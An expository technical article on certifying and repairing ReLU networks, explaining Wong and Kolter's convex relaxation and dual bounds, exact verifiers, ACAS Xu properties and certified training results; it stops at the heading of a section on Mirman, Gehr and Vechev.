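# Convex relaxation and abstract interpretation for certifying and repairing neural networks: the methods of Wong and Kolter and of Mirman et al., and the exact alternatives

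## What does it mean to certify or repair a neural network?

Certifying a neural network means proving that it behaves acceptably on every input in some region, including inputs nobody has tried. Repairing a network that fails means changing its weights until the proof succeeds. This field, called neural network verification, borrows much of its method from the verification of ordinary software. One large difference, as Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, is that nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat, so nobody can prove that a network does it correctly. Researchers instead use narrower requirements that they can write down, such as that a slightly brighter copy of a cat photograph still gets the label "cat".

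In 2018 two groups separately showed how to train networks for which such proofs succeed. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2018) used linear programming. In *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018) used abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis. Both methods enclose everything the network can output in a simpler, larger set and train against the worst point of that set. Later researchers working on repair argued that such enclosures are too loose and computed the outputs exactly instead.

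### Reachable sets and safety properties

A ReLU network alternates two operations. An affine map multiplies the current vector by a matrix of weights and adds a constant vector; then the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces every negative entry with zero. Starting from the input $z_1 = x$, Wong and Kolter write this as

$$\hat{z}_{i+1} = W_i z_i + b_i, \qquad z_i = \max(0, \hat{z}_i),$$

and the last affine map gives the output, with no ReLU after it. Each ReLU neuron either passes its input through unchanged or outputs zero. Fix which neurons do which, and only affine maps remain, and a chain of affine maps is itself one affine map. So a ReLU network is piecewise linear: its input space divides into regions, with a single affine function on each. A network with $n$ neurons can have up to $2^n$ such combinations, which is where most of the computational trouble comes from.

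Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues, in the 2022 version of *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, define a safety property as an input region $I$ and a set $U$ of outputs that no input in $I$ may produce. The region $I$ is a box with a lower and an upper limit for each input, and $U$ must be a set described by linear inequalities or a union of several such sets. The reachable set $O = \{f(x) : x \in I\}$ contains every output of the network $f$ on the region, and the network is safe exactly when $O$ and $U$ have no point in common. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, express the same idea in software verification terms, as a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output.

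A network with two inputs and two ReLU neurons is enough to see all of this at work. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each range over $[-1, 1]$, and let

$$h_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad h_2 = x_1 - x_2, \qquad y = \max(0, h_1) + \max(0, h_2).$$

Kwiatkowska and Zhang use the same first layer in a larger worked example. The lines $h_1 = 0$ and $h_2 = 0$ are the diagonals of the square input region. They cut it into four triangles, and $y$ has one formula on each.

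| Triangle | Sign of $h_1$ | Sign of $h_2$ | Formula for $y$ | Values of $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | positive | positive | $2x_1$ | 0 to 2 |
| Top | positive | negative | $x_1 + x_2$ | 0 to 2 |
| Bottom | negative | positive | $x_1 - x_2$ | 0 to 2 |
| Left | negative | negative | 0 | 0 |

The output lies between 0 and 2 on every triangle, and the right-hand triangle produces every value in that range, so the reachable set is exactly $[0, 2]$. The output reaches its maximum at every point on the right edge, where $x_1 = 1$.

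### Robustness as a safety property

Much of the interest in certification comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs that look the same to a person as ordinary ones but that a network gets wrong. Researchers usually define "look the same" with a perturbation radius, epsilon, the largest change allowed to each input coordinate. Images in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 pixels with grey levels from 0 to 1. An epsilon of 0.1 lets each of the 784 pixels change by up to a tenth of the scale from black to white, so the allowed images form a box around the original.

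A digit classifier outputs ten scores and picks the digit with the highest. The network is robust at an image if the right digit keeps the highest score everywhere in the box around that image. This is a safety property whose input region is the box and whose unsafe set is a union of nine half-spaces, one for each wrong digit, where that digit scores at least as high as the right one. Wong and Kolter call the set of outputs reachable from such a box the "adversarial polytope". Robustness properties number in the thousands, with one small box per image, while a property for a controller is more often a single statement about a large region that isn't centred on a data point.

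### Tests, attacks and enclosures

A test checks only one of the infinitely many inputs in a box. Suppose outputs of 1.9999 or more are unsafe for the small network. The inputs that produce them form a thin strip along the right edge of the square, and a random input lands there about once in 40,000 tries. Ten thousand random tests would have a 78% chance of all passing even though the network is unsafe.

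An attack such as PGD (projected gradient descent) searches more cleverly. It starts somewhere in the box, steps repeatedly in the direction that makes the output worse, and moves back into the box whenever a step leaves it. On the small network, PGD finds $y = 2$ from starting points in three of the four triangles. In the left triangle $y$ is flat, so the gradient is zero and the attack never moves. Restarting from new random points helps here, and *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports PGD runs with five random restarts. But a failed search doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists, however many restarts it uses. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, compared PGD with a solver that can decide each case exactly, and found adversarial examples inside the allowed box that PGD had missed.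 PGD was far more likely to miss them when the distance to the nearest one was close to the limit epsilon. Some defences also looked sound only until a better attack arrived. Wong and Kolter recall that researchers had broken many of the defences submitted to what was then the latest ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, before the reviewing was over.

An over-approximation is a set that contains the whole reachable set and possibly some points that the network never outputs. In the small network, $h_1$ and $h_2$ each lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs at most 2, and $y$ lies in $[0, 4]$. The network never outputs values in the upper half of that interval, because $h_1$ reaches 2 only at the corner $(1, 1)$, where $h_2$ is 0. The interval can still prove safety with only a few additions. If the unsafe outputs are those of 5 or more, $[0, 4]$ contains none of them, so neither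 does the reachable set, and the network is safe for all of the infinitely many inputs considered.

Suppose the unsafe outputs begin at 3. The interval $[0, 4]$ overlaps them, although the network's output never exceeds 2. If the unsafe outputs begin at 1.5 instead, the interval still overlaps them, but now the network can produce them. An overlap alone therefore doesn't show whether the network is safe or unsafe. Wong and Kolter openly accept this limitation. They also propose using their bound to flag possible adversarial examples among new inputs. This check misses no adversarial example within the chosen epsilon, but it can also flag ordinary images.

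A verifier is sound if it never calls an unsafe network safe, and complete if, given enough time, it always settles whether the property holds. The interval calculation is sound but incomplete. Working through the four triangles one at a time is sound and complete. It would prove the network safe when the limit is 3 and produce a counterexample, such as $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$, when the limit is 1.5. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so the worst-case running time of every known complete method grows steeply with the number of neurons. In practice people set a time limit, and then, as Tjeng and colleagues note, a complete verifier leaves some questions open just as an incomplete one does. Its remaining advantage is that it settles more of them when given more time.

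### Verifying, training and repairing

Verification determines whether a network satisfies a given property, without changing the weights or the property.

Certified training optimizes the weights against the bound used in the proof, which makes the network more robust and its robustness easier to prove. The second effect matters because a network can be robust even when the available bounds are too loose to prove it. Tjeng and colleagues computed the true distance to the nearest adversarial example for small MNIST networks and compared it with the distance that incomplete verifiers could guarantee. When distance was measured as the largest change to any pixel, the best guarantee was less than half the true distance, so a network robust at 0.1 would get a certificate for only about 0.05.

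Repair starts from a trained network that violates at least one property on a list. Yang and colleagues look for new weights, starting from the old ones, under which every property provably holds. They also define a harder variant, minimal repair, in which the new weights must stay as close as possible to the old. Some condition of this sort is necessary because a controller that gives the same advice in every situation satisfies many safety properties but is useless.

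### Between the attack and the certificate

The worst-case error of a classifier is the share of test images that it gets wrong under some allowed perturbation. Computing it exactly is often too slow, but attacks and certificates trap it between two numbers. Every image on which an attack succeeds certainly counts as an error. Every correctly classified image with a certificate certainly does not. If certified error means the share of test images without a certificate, then

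$$\text{clean error} \le \text{PGD error} \le \text{worst-case error} \le \text{certified error}.$$

For an MNIST network with ordinary training, Wong and Kolter report a clean error of 1.07%, a PGD error of 81.68% and a certified error of 100% at an epsilon of 0.1. The network is plainly fragile, and the certificate adds no information at all. For a network trained with their own method the corresponding figures are 1.80%, 4.11% and 5.82%. Tjeng and colleagues later ran their exact solver on networks trained this way and found where the truth lay. (They give the clean error at 0.1 as 1.89%; the PGD and certified figures agree.)

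| Epsilon | Clean error | PGD error | Exact worst-case error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |

MNIST has 10,000 test images, so in the first row PGD failed to find 27 vulnerable images, while 144 robust images had no certificate. In every row the exact figure is closer to the PGD figure than to the certified one. PGD therefore gave the better estimate for these networks, but only the certified figure came with a guarantee. The attack also becomes less reliable as epsilon grows, and at 0.4 it understates the error by almost ten percentage points.

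These networks are a favourable case, since their training made them easy to verify. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the gap also closed for networks trained by Wong and Kolter's method, where the exact solver finished in time. For networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the solver hit its time limit and a gap remained, which was especially wide for some of the ordinary networks.

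### The ACAS Xu networks

The other standard test in this field is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that tells the aircraft whether to turn when another one, the intruder, comes near. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was uncomfortably large for certified avionics hardware. They then explored neural networks that approximate the table in under 3 megabytes. There are 45 of these networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers. The five inputs are the distance to the intruder, two angles and the speeds of the two aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to either side. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score,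 whereas a digit classifier chooses the digit with the highest.

An earlier certification effort for the system ran 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues point out that this cannot rule out faults between the simulated points, and they wrote down ten properties to prove instead. Property 3 covers an intruder that is nearly dead ahead and flying towards the aircraft:

- The distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet.
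- The intruder's direction is within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead.
- The intruder's heading is at least 3.10 radians away from the aircraft's own, which is almost exactly opposite.
- The aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.

At those speeds the two would meet in less than a second if they were at the same height. The unsafe set contains every output in which "clear of conflict" has the lowest of the five scores. Reluplex, the complete verifier that Katz and colleagues built, proved the property for all 42 networks to which it applies, in just under eight hours in total. Property 8 concerns a single network and requires that, with a large vertical separation and a previous advice of "weak left", the next advice be "weak left" or "clear of conflict". Reluplex found an input that violates it. On property 7, whose input region includes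 intruders at every angle, the solver ran out of time. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a framework for convolutional networks, still cites these results as a sign that the technique could work on real networks.

Yang and colleagues count 35 of the 45 networks as violating at least one property, which makes the set a natural test for repair. Nearly all of those failures concern property 2, which requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring option when the intruder is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues found violations in 35 of the 36 networks to which it applies, but the behaviour was later judged acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. So "unsafe" in this literature means only that a network violates a specified property. Albarghouthi argues that choosing the right properties is harder than verifying them.

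### How certified training came to stand beside repair

Wong and Kolter's 2018 paper describes a defence against adversarial examples, and Mirman and colleagues' paper of the same year aims to train large networks that are "certifiably robust to adversarial perturbations". Neither presents its method as repair. The grouping of the two methods comes from *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (2021), the earlier version of the paper by Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues. Its introduction surveys ways to make networks safer, notes that training on individual adversarial examples provides no guarantees, and cites both 2018 papers as attempts to solve that problem by bringing reachability analysis into training. The 2022 version adds ART, a method Lin and colleagues published in 2020 for training networks to satisfy given safety properties.

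This is a fair description of the mathematics. What Wong and Kolter call the adversarial polytope is a reachable set, and *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (2019) similarly describes the method of Mirman and colleagues as computing a superset of the network's possible outputs. But the tasks differ more than the grouping suggests. The 2018 methods train against a small box around every training example, whereas repair on ACAS Xu deals with a few properties, some of them over very large regions. This difference matters for Yang and colleagues' objection that approximation error accumulates through the network until, for large input regions or complex networks, the computed worst case is too far from the real one to train on without losing accuracy. Their experimental support in 2022 comes from a comparison with ART on the ACAS Xu networks, not from running either of the 2018 methods.

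## How did Wong and Kolter bound everything a network can output?

Wong and Kolter needed a bound on a network's worst output that could be recalculated for every image at every step of training. Exact methods were far too slow for this, so Wong and Kolter enlarged the reachable set until it became convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. If the enlarged set also has flat faces, finding its worst point is a linear program, a standard optimization problem with reliable solvers. Those solvers would still have been too slow, and most of the paper's cleverness is in avoiding them.

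### The triangle relaxation

Certifying an image $x$ with correct class $y$ means proving that changing each pixel by up to $\epsilon$ cannot change the network's answer. It is enough to know the smallest possible margin for each wrong class $j$, without a full description of the reachable set. The margin is the score of $y$ minus the score of $j$, or $c^T \hat{z}_k$, where $\hat{z}_k$ is the vector of output scores and $c$ has a 1 in position $y$, a −1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. If the smallest margin is positive for all nine wrong digits, no allowed perturbation changes the answer.

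Everything that connects the pixels to the margin is linear except the ReLUs. The box around the image is a set of linear inequalities, and each affine map is a linear equation.

Suppose a neuron's input $\hat{z}$ stays between a lower bound $\ell$ and an upper bound $u$ over the whole box. If $\ell \ge 0$, the neuron passes its input through and $z = \hat{z}$. If $u \le 0$, it outputs zero. Both cases are linear already. An unstable neuron, with $\ell < 0 < u$, has a bent graph that runs from $(\ell, 0)$ along the axis to the origin and then up to $(u, u)$. Wong and Kolter replace this graph with the triangle that has those three points as its corners:

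$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge \hat{z}, \qquad z \le \frac{u(\hat{z} - \ell)}{u - \ell}.$$

For a single neuron, this triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the graph of the ReLU. The largest error occurs at $\hat{z} = 0$, where the true output is 0 and the triangle allows anything up to $-\ell u/(u - \ell)$. With bounds of −2 and 2 the error can reach 1, but with bounds of −0.1 and 2 it is below 0.1. The error is therefore large only when the bounds are far from zero on both sides.

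Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, had already used the triangle's three inequalities inside a complete verifier. The verifier searches through the on and off states of the neurons, and the relaxation lets it discard large groups of combinations at once. Ehlers got rough neuron bounds from interval arithmetic, then tightened them by solving two linear programs per neuron. The verifier was meant for finished networks, so it didn't have to be fast enough to use in training.

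### One linear program for each wrong class

With every unstable ReLU replaced by its triangle, the search for the smallest margin becomes

$$\begin{aligned} \text{minimize} \quad & c^T \hat{z}_k \\ \text{subject to} \quad & |z_1 - x| \le \epsilon \ \text{ in every coordinate}, \\ & \hat{z}_{i+1} = W_i z_i + b_i \ \text{ for every layer}, \\ & (\hat{z}_i, z_i) \ \text{ in the triangle, or on the line if stable}. \end{aligned}$$

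The relaxed set contains every output the network can produce, so the smallest margin over that set can't be larger than the network's true smallest margin. If it is positive, it certifies the network's prediction. A negative value is inconclusive, as with any over-approximation, because it may come from a point the network can't output.

A demonstration by Locus Lab (2019), Wong and Kolter's research group, shows both outcomes. It uses twelve random points in the plane, divided into two classes, and an ordinary network with 100 hidden neurons that classifies all twelve correctly. The linear program certifies eight of the points against changes of up to 0.08 per coordinate. For three of the other four, the box of allowed changes crosses the network's decision boundary, so no proof exists. The last point's box lies entirely on the correct side, as the plot shows, but the relaxation is too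 loose to prove it.

Looseness gets much worse on real data, and computing the bounds with linear programs is also slow. The MNIST network that Wong and Kolter trained has 4,804 hidden neurons. Bounds for the 3,136 in the first layer follow directly from the size of the box. Bounding each of the rest with two linear programs, as Ehlers did, would take more than 3,000 programs per image and about 200 million for one pass through MNIST's 60,000 training images.

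### Why a rough answer is still a valid bound

Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program with the same optimal value. Any point that satisfies the dual's constraints gives a valid bound, so certification doesn't require solving the dual.

The small network $y = \max(0, x_1 + x_2) + \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ shows why. Its input box has centre 0 and radius 1, and its two ReLU inputs, $h_1$ and $h_2$, both have bounds of −2 and 2, so the upper edge of each triangle is $z \le h/2 + 1$. Adding the two inequalities gives

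$$y \le \frac{h_1 + h_2}{2} + 2 = x_1 + 2 \le 3.$$

This improves on the interval bound of $y \le 4$ because $x_2$ cancels out. If outputs of 3.5 or more were unsafe, the new bound would be enough to prove the network safe, but the interval bound would not.

This derivation multiplies some of the program's inequalities by non-negative weights (all equal to 1 here) and adds them up. The result is true for any such weights, but it is useful only if everything cancels except the output on one side and a number on the other. The weights are the dual variables, and a feasible dual point is a set of weights for which this cancellation happens. Every feasible dual point gives a valid bound, though a poor choice of weights gives a loose one. The weights in this example are the best available, because the relaxed network can output 3 at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$, where each triangle allows 1.5 and the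 true neuron outputs 1. The gap between 3 and the true maximum of 2 comes from the triangles.

Each triangle has two lower edges, $z \ge 0$ and $z \ge h$. Weighting them by $1 - \alpha$ and $\alpha$ gives the lower bound $z \ge \alpha h$, where we can choose any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Summing these bounds gives $y \ge x_1 \ge -1$ when $\alpha = 0.5$, and $y \ge 0$ when $\alpha = 0$, which matches the true minimum.

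### The dual as a backward pass

In a deep network the same cancellation has to happen at every layer, and Wong and Kolter found that working it out looks very much like backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in ordinary training. The weights start at the output with $\nu_k = -c$ and move backwards. At each affine map they multiply by the transposed weight matrix, $\hat{\nu}_i = W_i^T \nu_{i+1}$. At each ReLU neuron they change according to the neuron's bounds:

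$$\nu = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } u \le 0, \\ \hat{\nu} & \text{if } \ell \ge 0, \\ \dfrac{u}{u - \ell}\,[\hat{\nu}]_+ - \alpha\,[\hat{\nu}]_- & \text{if the neuron is unstable.} \end{cases}$$

Here $[\hat{\nu}]_+$ is the positive part of $\hat{\nu}$ and $[\hat{\nu}]_-$ the size of its negative part. Ordinary backpropagation multiplies by 0 or 1 at each ReLU, depending on whether the neuron is off or on. The dual network does the same for stable neurons and uses a fraction for unstable ones. Once the pass reaches the input, the lower bound on the margin is

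$$J = -\sum_i \nu_{i+1}^T b_i \;-\; x^T \hat{\nu}_1 \;-\; \epsilon \lVert \hat{\nu}_1 \rVert_1 \;+\; \sum_{\text{unstable}} \ell\,[\nu]_+ .$$

The first two terms give the margin of a linear approximation of the network at the original image. The third term subtracts the most that the perturbation can reduce this margin, where $\lVert \hat{\nu}_1 \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $\hat{\nu}_1$. In the last term, $\ell$ is negative, so each unstable neuron can only lower the bound.

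The first two terms are zero because the small network has no constant vectors and its box is centred on 0. We minimize $-y$ to get an upper bound on $y$.

| Step | Lower bound, $\alpha = 0.5$ | Lower bound, $\alpha = 0$ | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| $\nu_3$ | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| $\hat{\nu}_2$ | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| $\nu_2$ | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
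| $\hat{\nu}_1$ | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Cost of the perturbation | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cost of the unstable neurons | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| $J$ | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| Conclusion | $y \ge -1$ | $y \ge 0$ | $y \le 3$ |

The best values of $\alpha$ depend on the image and on the wrong class, and finding them would require solving an optimization problem in every training step. Wong and Kolter instead fix $\alpha = u/(u - \ell)$ for every unstable neuron. This replaces the two lower edges of the triangle with one line through the origin, parallel to the upper edge. In the small network, this choice gives $\alpha = 0.5$ and therefore the weaker lower bound of −1.

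This choice makes the bounds faster to compute. An unstable neuron multiplies $\hat{\nu}$ by the same fraction whether $\hat{\nu}$ is positive or negative, so the whole backward pass is a linear map, and the next step can use this to share work across many neurons. Later methods choose $\alpha$ more carefully, but *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* reports that even solving the full linear program to optimality improves on Wong and Kolter's bounds only slightly.

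### Bounds for the hidden neurons

To draw the triangles, we still need values for $\ell$ and $u$. These are easy to compute for the first hidden layer. At the original image $x$, a neuron with weights $w$ and constant $b$ receives $w^T x + b$. Changing every pixel by up to $\epsilon$ can raise or lower this input by as much as $\epsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$, so the exact bounds are $\ell = w^T x + b - \epsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$ and $u = w^T x + b + \epsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$.

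For later layers, Wong and Kolter treat each hidden neuron as the output of a shorter network and apply the same dual bound. The first layer's bounds fix the first layer's triangles, which give bounds for the second layer, and so on to the output. Because the fixed choice of $\alpha$ makes everything linear, the algorithm can keep the matrices it has built so far and multiply them by one more layer each time. A single forward sweep therefore produces all the bounds, without a new backward pass for each neuron.

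If the bounds on one layer are too wide, its triangles are too large, which widens the bounds on the next layer. This is why approximation error accumulates, which researchers working on repair later complained about.

### Training against the worst case

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, depends only on the margins $m_j$ between the right class and each wrong class $j$. It equals

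$$\log\Bigl(1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{-m_j}\Bigr),$$

which grows as any margin shrinks. Putting the lower bound $J_j$ in place of each margin therefore gives a number at least as large as the loss under any allowed perturbation. Wong and Kolter minimize this robust loss instead of the ordinary one. The neuron bounds, the dual network and the final sum all consist of operations that standard software can differentiate, so training can proceed by gradient descent as usual, with the weights affecting the loss both directly and through every $\ell$ and $u$.

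The robust loss is also approximate because it uses a separate worst-case input for each wrong class, while an attacker has to pick one input for all of them. The loss can therefore be higher than any an attacker could cause. This doesn't weaken the certificate, which only requires that every margin stay positive.

Minimizing an upper bound on the worst-case loss also has an advantage over training on the results of an attack. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* explains that an attack gives only a lower bound on that loss, so the optimizer can reach parameters for which the loss is high but the attack fails to reveal it. A loose upper bound overstates the loss, so the optimizer tends to move away from parameters where the bound is loose.

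### Which inputs the certificate covers

If all the bounds $J_j$ are positive for a training image, no perturbation within $\epsilon$ can make the network misclassify it. This proof covers only the box around that image, so each new image needs its own calculation. Repeating the calculation for every image in a labelled test set gives the certified error.

Once the network is in use, the right label is unknown, but one can still run the calculation with the label the network predicted. If the bounds are all positive, every input in the box provably gets that label, though the label may be wrong.

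This weaker statement is enough for the flagging that Wong and Kolter propose. If an attacker alters a correctly classified image, within $\epsilon$, so that the predicted label changes, then the original image lies in the box around the altered one and has a different label. No sound method could certify the altered image, so every such attack fails the check. The MNIST network described below has a certified error of 5.82%, which includes every test image that fails this check, so at most 5.82% of unaltered test images would raise a false alarm.

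### Experiments on four datasets

Wong and Kolter tested the method by comparing robust training with ordinary training on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), HAR (smartphone motion data labelled with activities such as walking) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). For MNIST they used a network with two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, and one fully connected layer of 100 neurons.

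| Dataset | Epsilon | Training | Clean error | PGD error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | ordinary | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | robust | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | ordinary | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | robust | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| HAR | 0.05 | ordinary | 4.95% | 63.82% | 81.56% |
| HAR | 0.05 | robust | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |
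| SVHN | 0.01 | ordinary | 16.01% | 83.43% | 100% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | robust | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

(The paper's text gives 42.09% for the last certified error; its table has 40.67%.)

Robust training lowered the PGD error on every dataset, and the robust networks' PGD and certified errors are close. On HAR they differ by less than half a percentage point, so the relaxation overestimates that network's worst-case error by very little. Robust training also raised the error on unperturbed inputs, slightly on MNIST but to more than double on Fashion-MNIST.

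The bound is useless on ordinary networks but becomes tight on networks trained on it, because that training leaves few neurons that need a triangle. Tjeng and colleagues counted neuron states in two networks with the MNIST architecture, one trained with Wong and Kolter's method and the other on PGD attacks. Over the box around a test image, an average of 121 of the first network's 4,804 neurons were unstable and about 3,130 were provably off. In the second network, 546 were unstable and about 875 were provably off. Training on the bound reduced the number of unstable neurons largely by switching neurons off, which may help explain the loss of clean accuracy.

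### The semidefinite alternative

At about the same time, three researchers at Stanford developed a different trainable certificate for networks with a single hidden layer, published as *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*. The margin can change by at most $\epsilon$ times the size of the largest gradient in the box, where size is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. In such a network, the gradient depends on the input only through the slopes of the hidden neurons. The method lets each slope take any value from 0 to 1, whether or not any input produces that combination. Finding the largest gradient then becomes a quadratic problem similar to maximum cut, a hard problem about dividing the nodes of a graph into two groups. Replacing the unknown vector with an unknown matrix turns it into a semidefinite program, which is convex and solvable.

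This bound on the gradient doesn't depend on the image, so one program per pair of classes is enough for the whole test set. Solving one program took about ten minutes, and solving all of them for a network with ten classes took around eight hours. Training doesn't require solving them, again because any value of the dual is a valid bound. The resulting MNIST network had 500 hidden neurons, a clean error of 4.2% and a certified error of 35% at an epsilon of 0.1.

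Wong and Kolter then trained a network of the same shape with their linear programming bound, and the Stanford group evaluated both networks with both certificates.

| Network trained with | PGD error | Semidefinite bound | Linear programming bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite bound | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| Linear programming bound | 22% | 93% | 26% |

Each network has a very high certified error under the bound it was not trained with, although both were fairly robust to the attack. Certified error therefore depends on both the network and the bound used to compute it.

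When Tjeng and colleagues ran their exact solver on a semidefinite-trained network, it often reached its time limit and could only place the worst-case error between 14.36% and 30.81%. About 298 of the network's 500 neurons were unstable. In theory, neither the semidefinite certificate nor the linear programming one is always better than the other, but the linear programming approach already worked on deeper networks. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) later extended the semidefinite approach to ReLU networks of any depth in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*. Their new relaxation was tighter and gave meaningful guarantees for three networks trained by other methods.

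### What makes training expensive

Wong and Kolter took about five hours to train the MNIST network on one GPU, which is slow for a network of that size. Most of the time goes into computing the term $\epsilon \lVert \hat{\nu}_1 \rVert_1$, which the algorithm needs for every hidden neuron as well as for the outputs. Contributions from the constant vectors $b_i$ take little computation, because one vector pushed through the layers covers all the neurons at once. This shortcut doesn't work for absolute values, so the algorithm must build a full matrix with an entry for each pair of input pixel and neuron, and similar matrices for the unstable neurons. A larger network has more vectors to push through the layers, and each one takes more work, so in the worst case the computation grows with the square of the number of neurons.

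Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, removed this obstacle with random numbers from the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with very heavy tails. If one multiplies the entries of a vector by independent Cauchy numbers and adds up the products, the absolute value of the result has a median equal to the sum of the absolute values of the entries. They therefore pass a fixed number of random vectors, say 50, through the dual network instead of one vector per pixel, and take the median. The amount of computation now grows in proportion to the size of the network. In a test on a single convolutional layer, the exact calculation ran out of memory at a little over 50,000 hidden neurons, while the random version handled 4.2 million in about a second.

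The median is an estimate and can fall below the true value, and the computed bound is then invalid. This is harmless during training, when nothing has to be proved. For certificates, the group computes the exact value, which takes less memory at test time because there are no gradients to store. For networks too large for the exact computation, they also derive a bound from estimates, with a small chance of failure. On the MNIST network, this would require 6,572 values to be estimated correctly at once. To be 99% sure of this, they would make ten estimates of each value, using 200 random vectors per estimate, then take the largest and raise it by 28%.

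### Residual networks and CIFAR-10

The same paper extends the method beyond plain stacks of layers. Modern image classifiers are often residual networks, whose skip connections carry a layer's output past the next few layers and then add it back in. Wong and colleagues derive a separate dual rule for each type of operation, so software can assemble the dual of a whole network automatically, much as it assembles gradients. Skip connections stay in the dual network but run in the opposite direction. The group found that batch normalization, a common technique that rescales the values inside a network, made the bounds worse. It centres neuron inputs around zero, where ReLUs are unstable.

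Their third addition is a cascade of networks. After training one network, they remove every training image it can certify, train a second network on the rest, and repeat. At test time, the cascade outputs the label from the first network that can certify its own prediction.

The experiments use MNIST and CIFAR-10, which is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Locus Lab reports that a standard residual network classifies 95% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, and that a PGD attack with an epsilon of 8/255 (eight of the 255 steps in a colour channel) reduces this to 0%.

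| Dataset and epsilon | Network | Certified error | Clean error | Cascade certified error | Cascade clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | small, exact training | 4.48% | 1.26% | – | – |
| MNIST, 0.1 | small | 4.99% | 1.37% | 3.13% | 3.13% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | large | 3.67% | 1.08% | 3.42% | 3.18% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | small | 52.75% | 38.91% | 39.35% | 39.35% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | large | 46.59% | 31.28% | 38.84% | 36.08% |
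| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | residual | 46.11% | 31.72% | 36.41% | 35.93% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | small | 79.25% | 72.24% | 71.71% | 71.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | large | 83.43% | 80.56% | 79.24% | 79.14% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | residual | 78.22% | 71.33% | 70.95% | 70.77% |

The paper's main result on MNIST is a drop in certified error from 5.8% to 3.1%, but about half of that drop did not come from the new techniques. The small network has the same architecture as Wong and Kolter's earlier one, and retraining it with the exact bound already reduced the error to 4.48%, presumably because of better training settings. The 3.1% also comes from a cascade whose clean error is more than twice that of the single network. The improvement is clearer on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where a single residual network reduced the certified error to 46% from the previous best of 80%.

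The results are poor for perturbations of 8/255. The best cascade misclassifies 71% of unperturbed images, where random guessing among ten classes would misclassify 90%. For comparison, the best network trained on attacks had an error of 53% while under attack, though without any proof. More capacity didn't reliably help, since the large network did worse than the small one. The group attributes this to the robust loss, which penalizes large weights so strongly that many filters end up at zero and much of a big network goes unused. Training the residual network on CIFAR-10 took 28 minutes per pass through the data, or about 28 hours for all 60 passes. The group also acknowledges that it is ironic for a paper about scaling to stop at CIFAR-10.

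Exact checks by Tjeng and colleagues help show how much of a high certified error comes from the network and how much from a loose proof. For a residual network trained at 8/255, with over 107,000 ReLUs, the certified error was 78.52% and the true worst-case error is between 77.29% and 77.60%. A better verifier could hardly have improved that result, because the network itself was bad. On MNIST with an epsilon of 0.3, the proofs were much looser. The large network had a certified error of 41.98% but a true worst-case error of about 24%. The small network had a lower certified error, 35.03%, but a slightly higher true one, 25.79%, so anyone choosing between the two by certified error would have picked the less robust network.

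## How did Mirman, Gehr and Vechev train with abstract interpretation?

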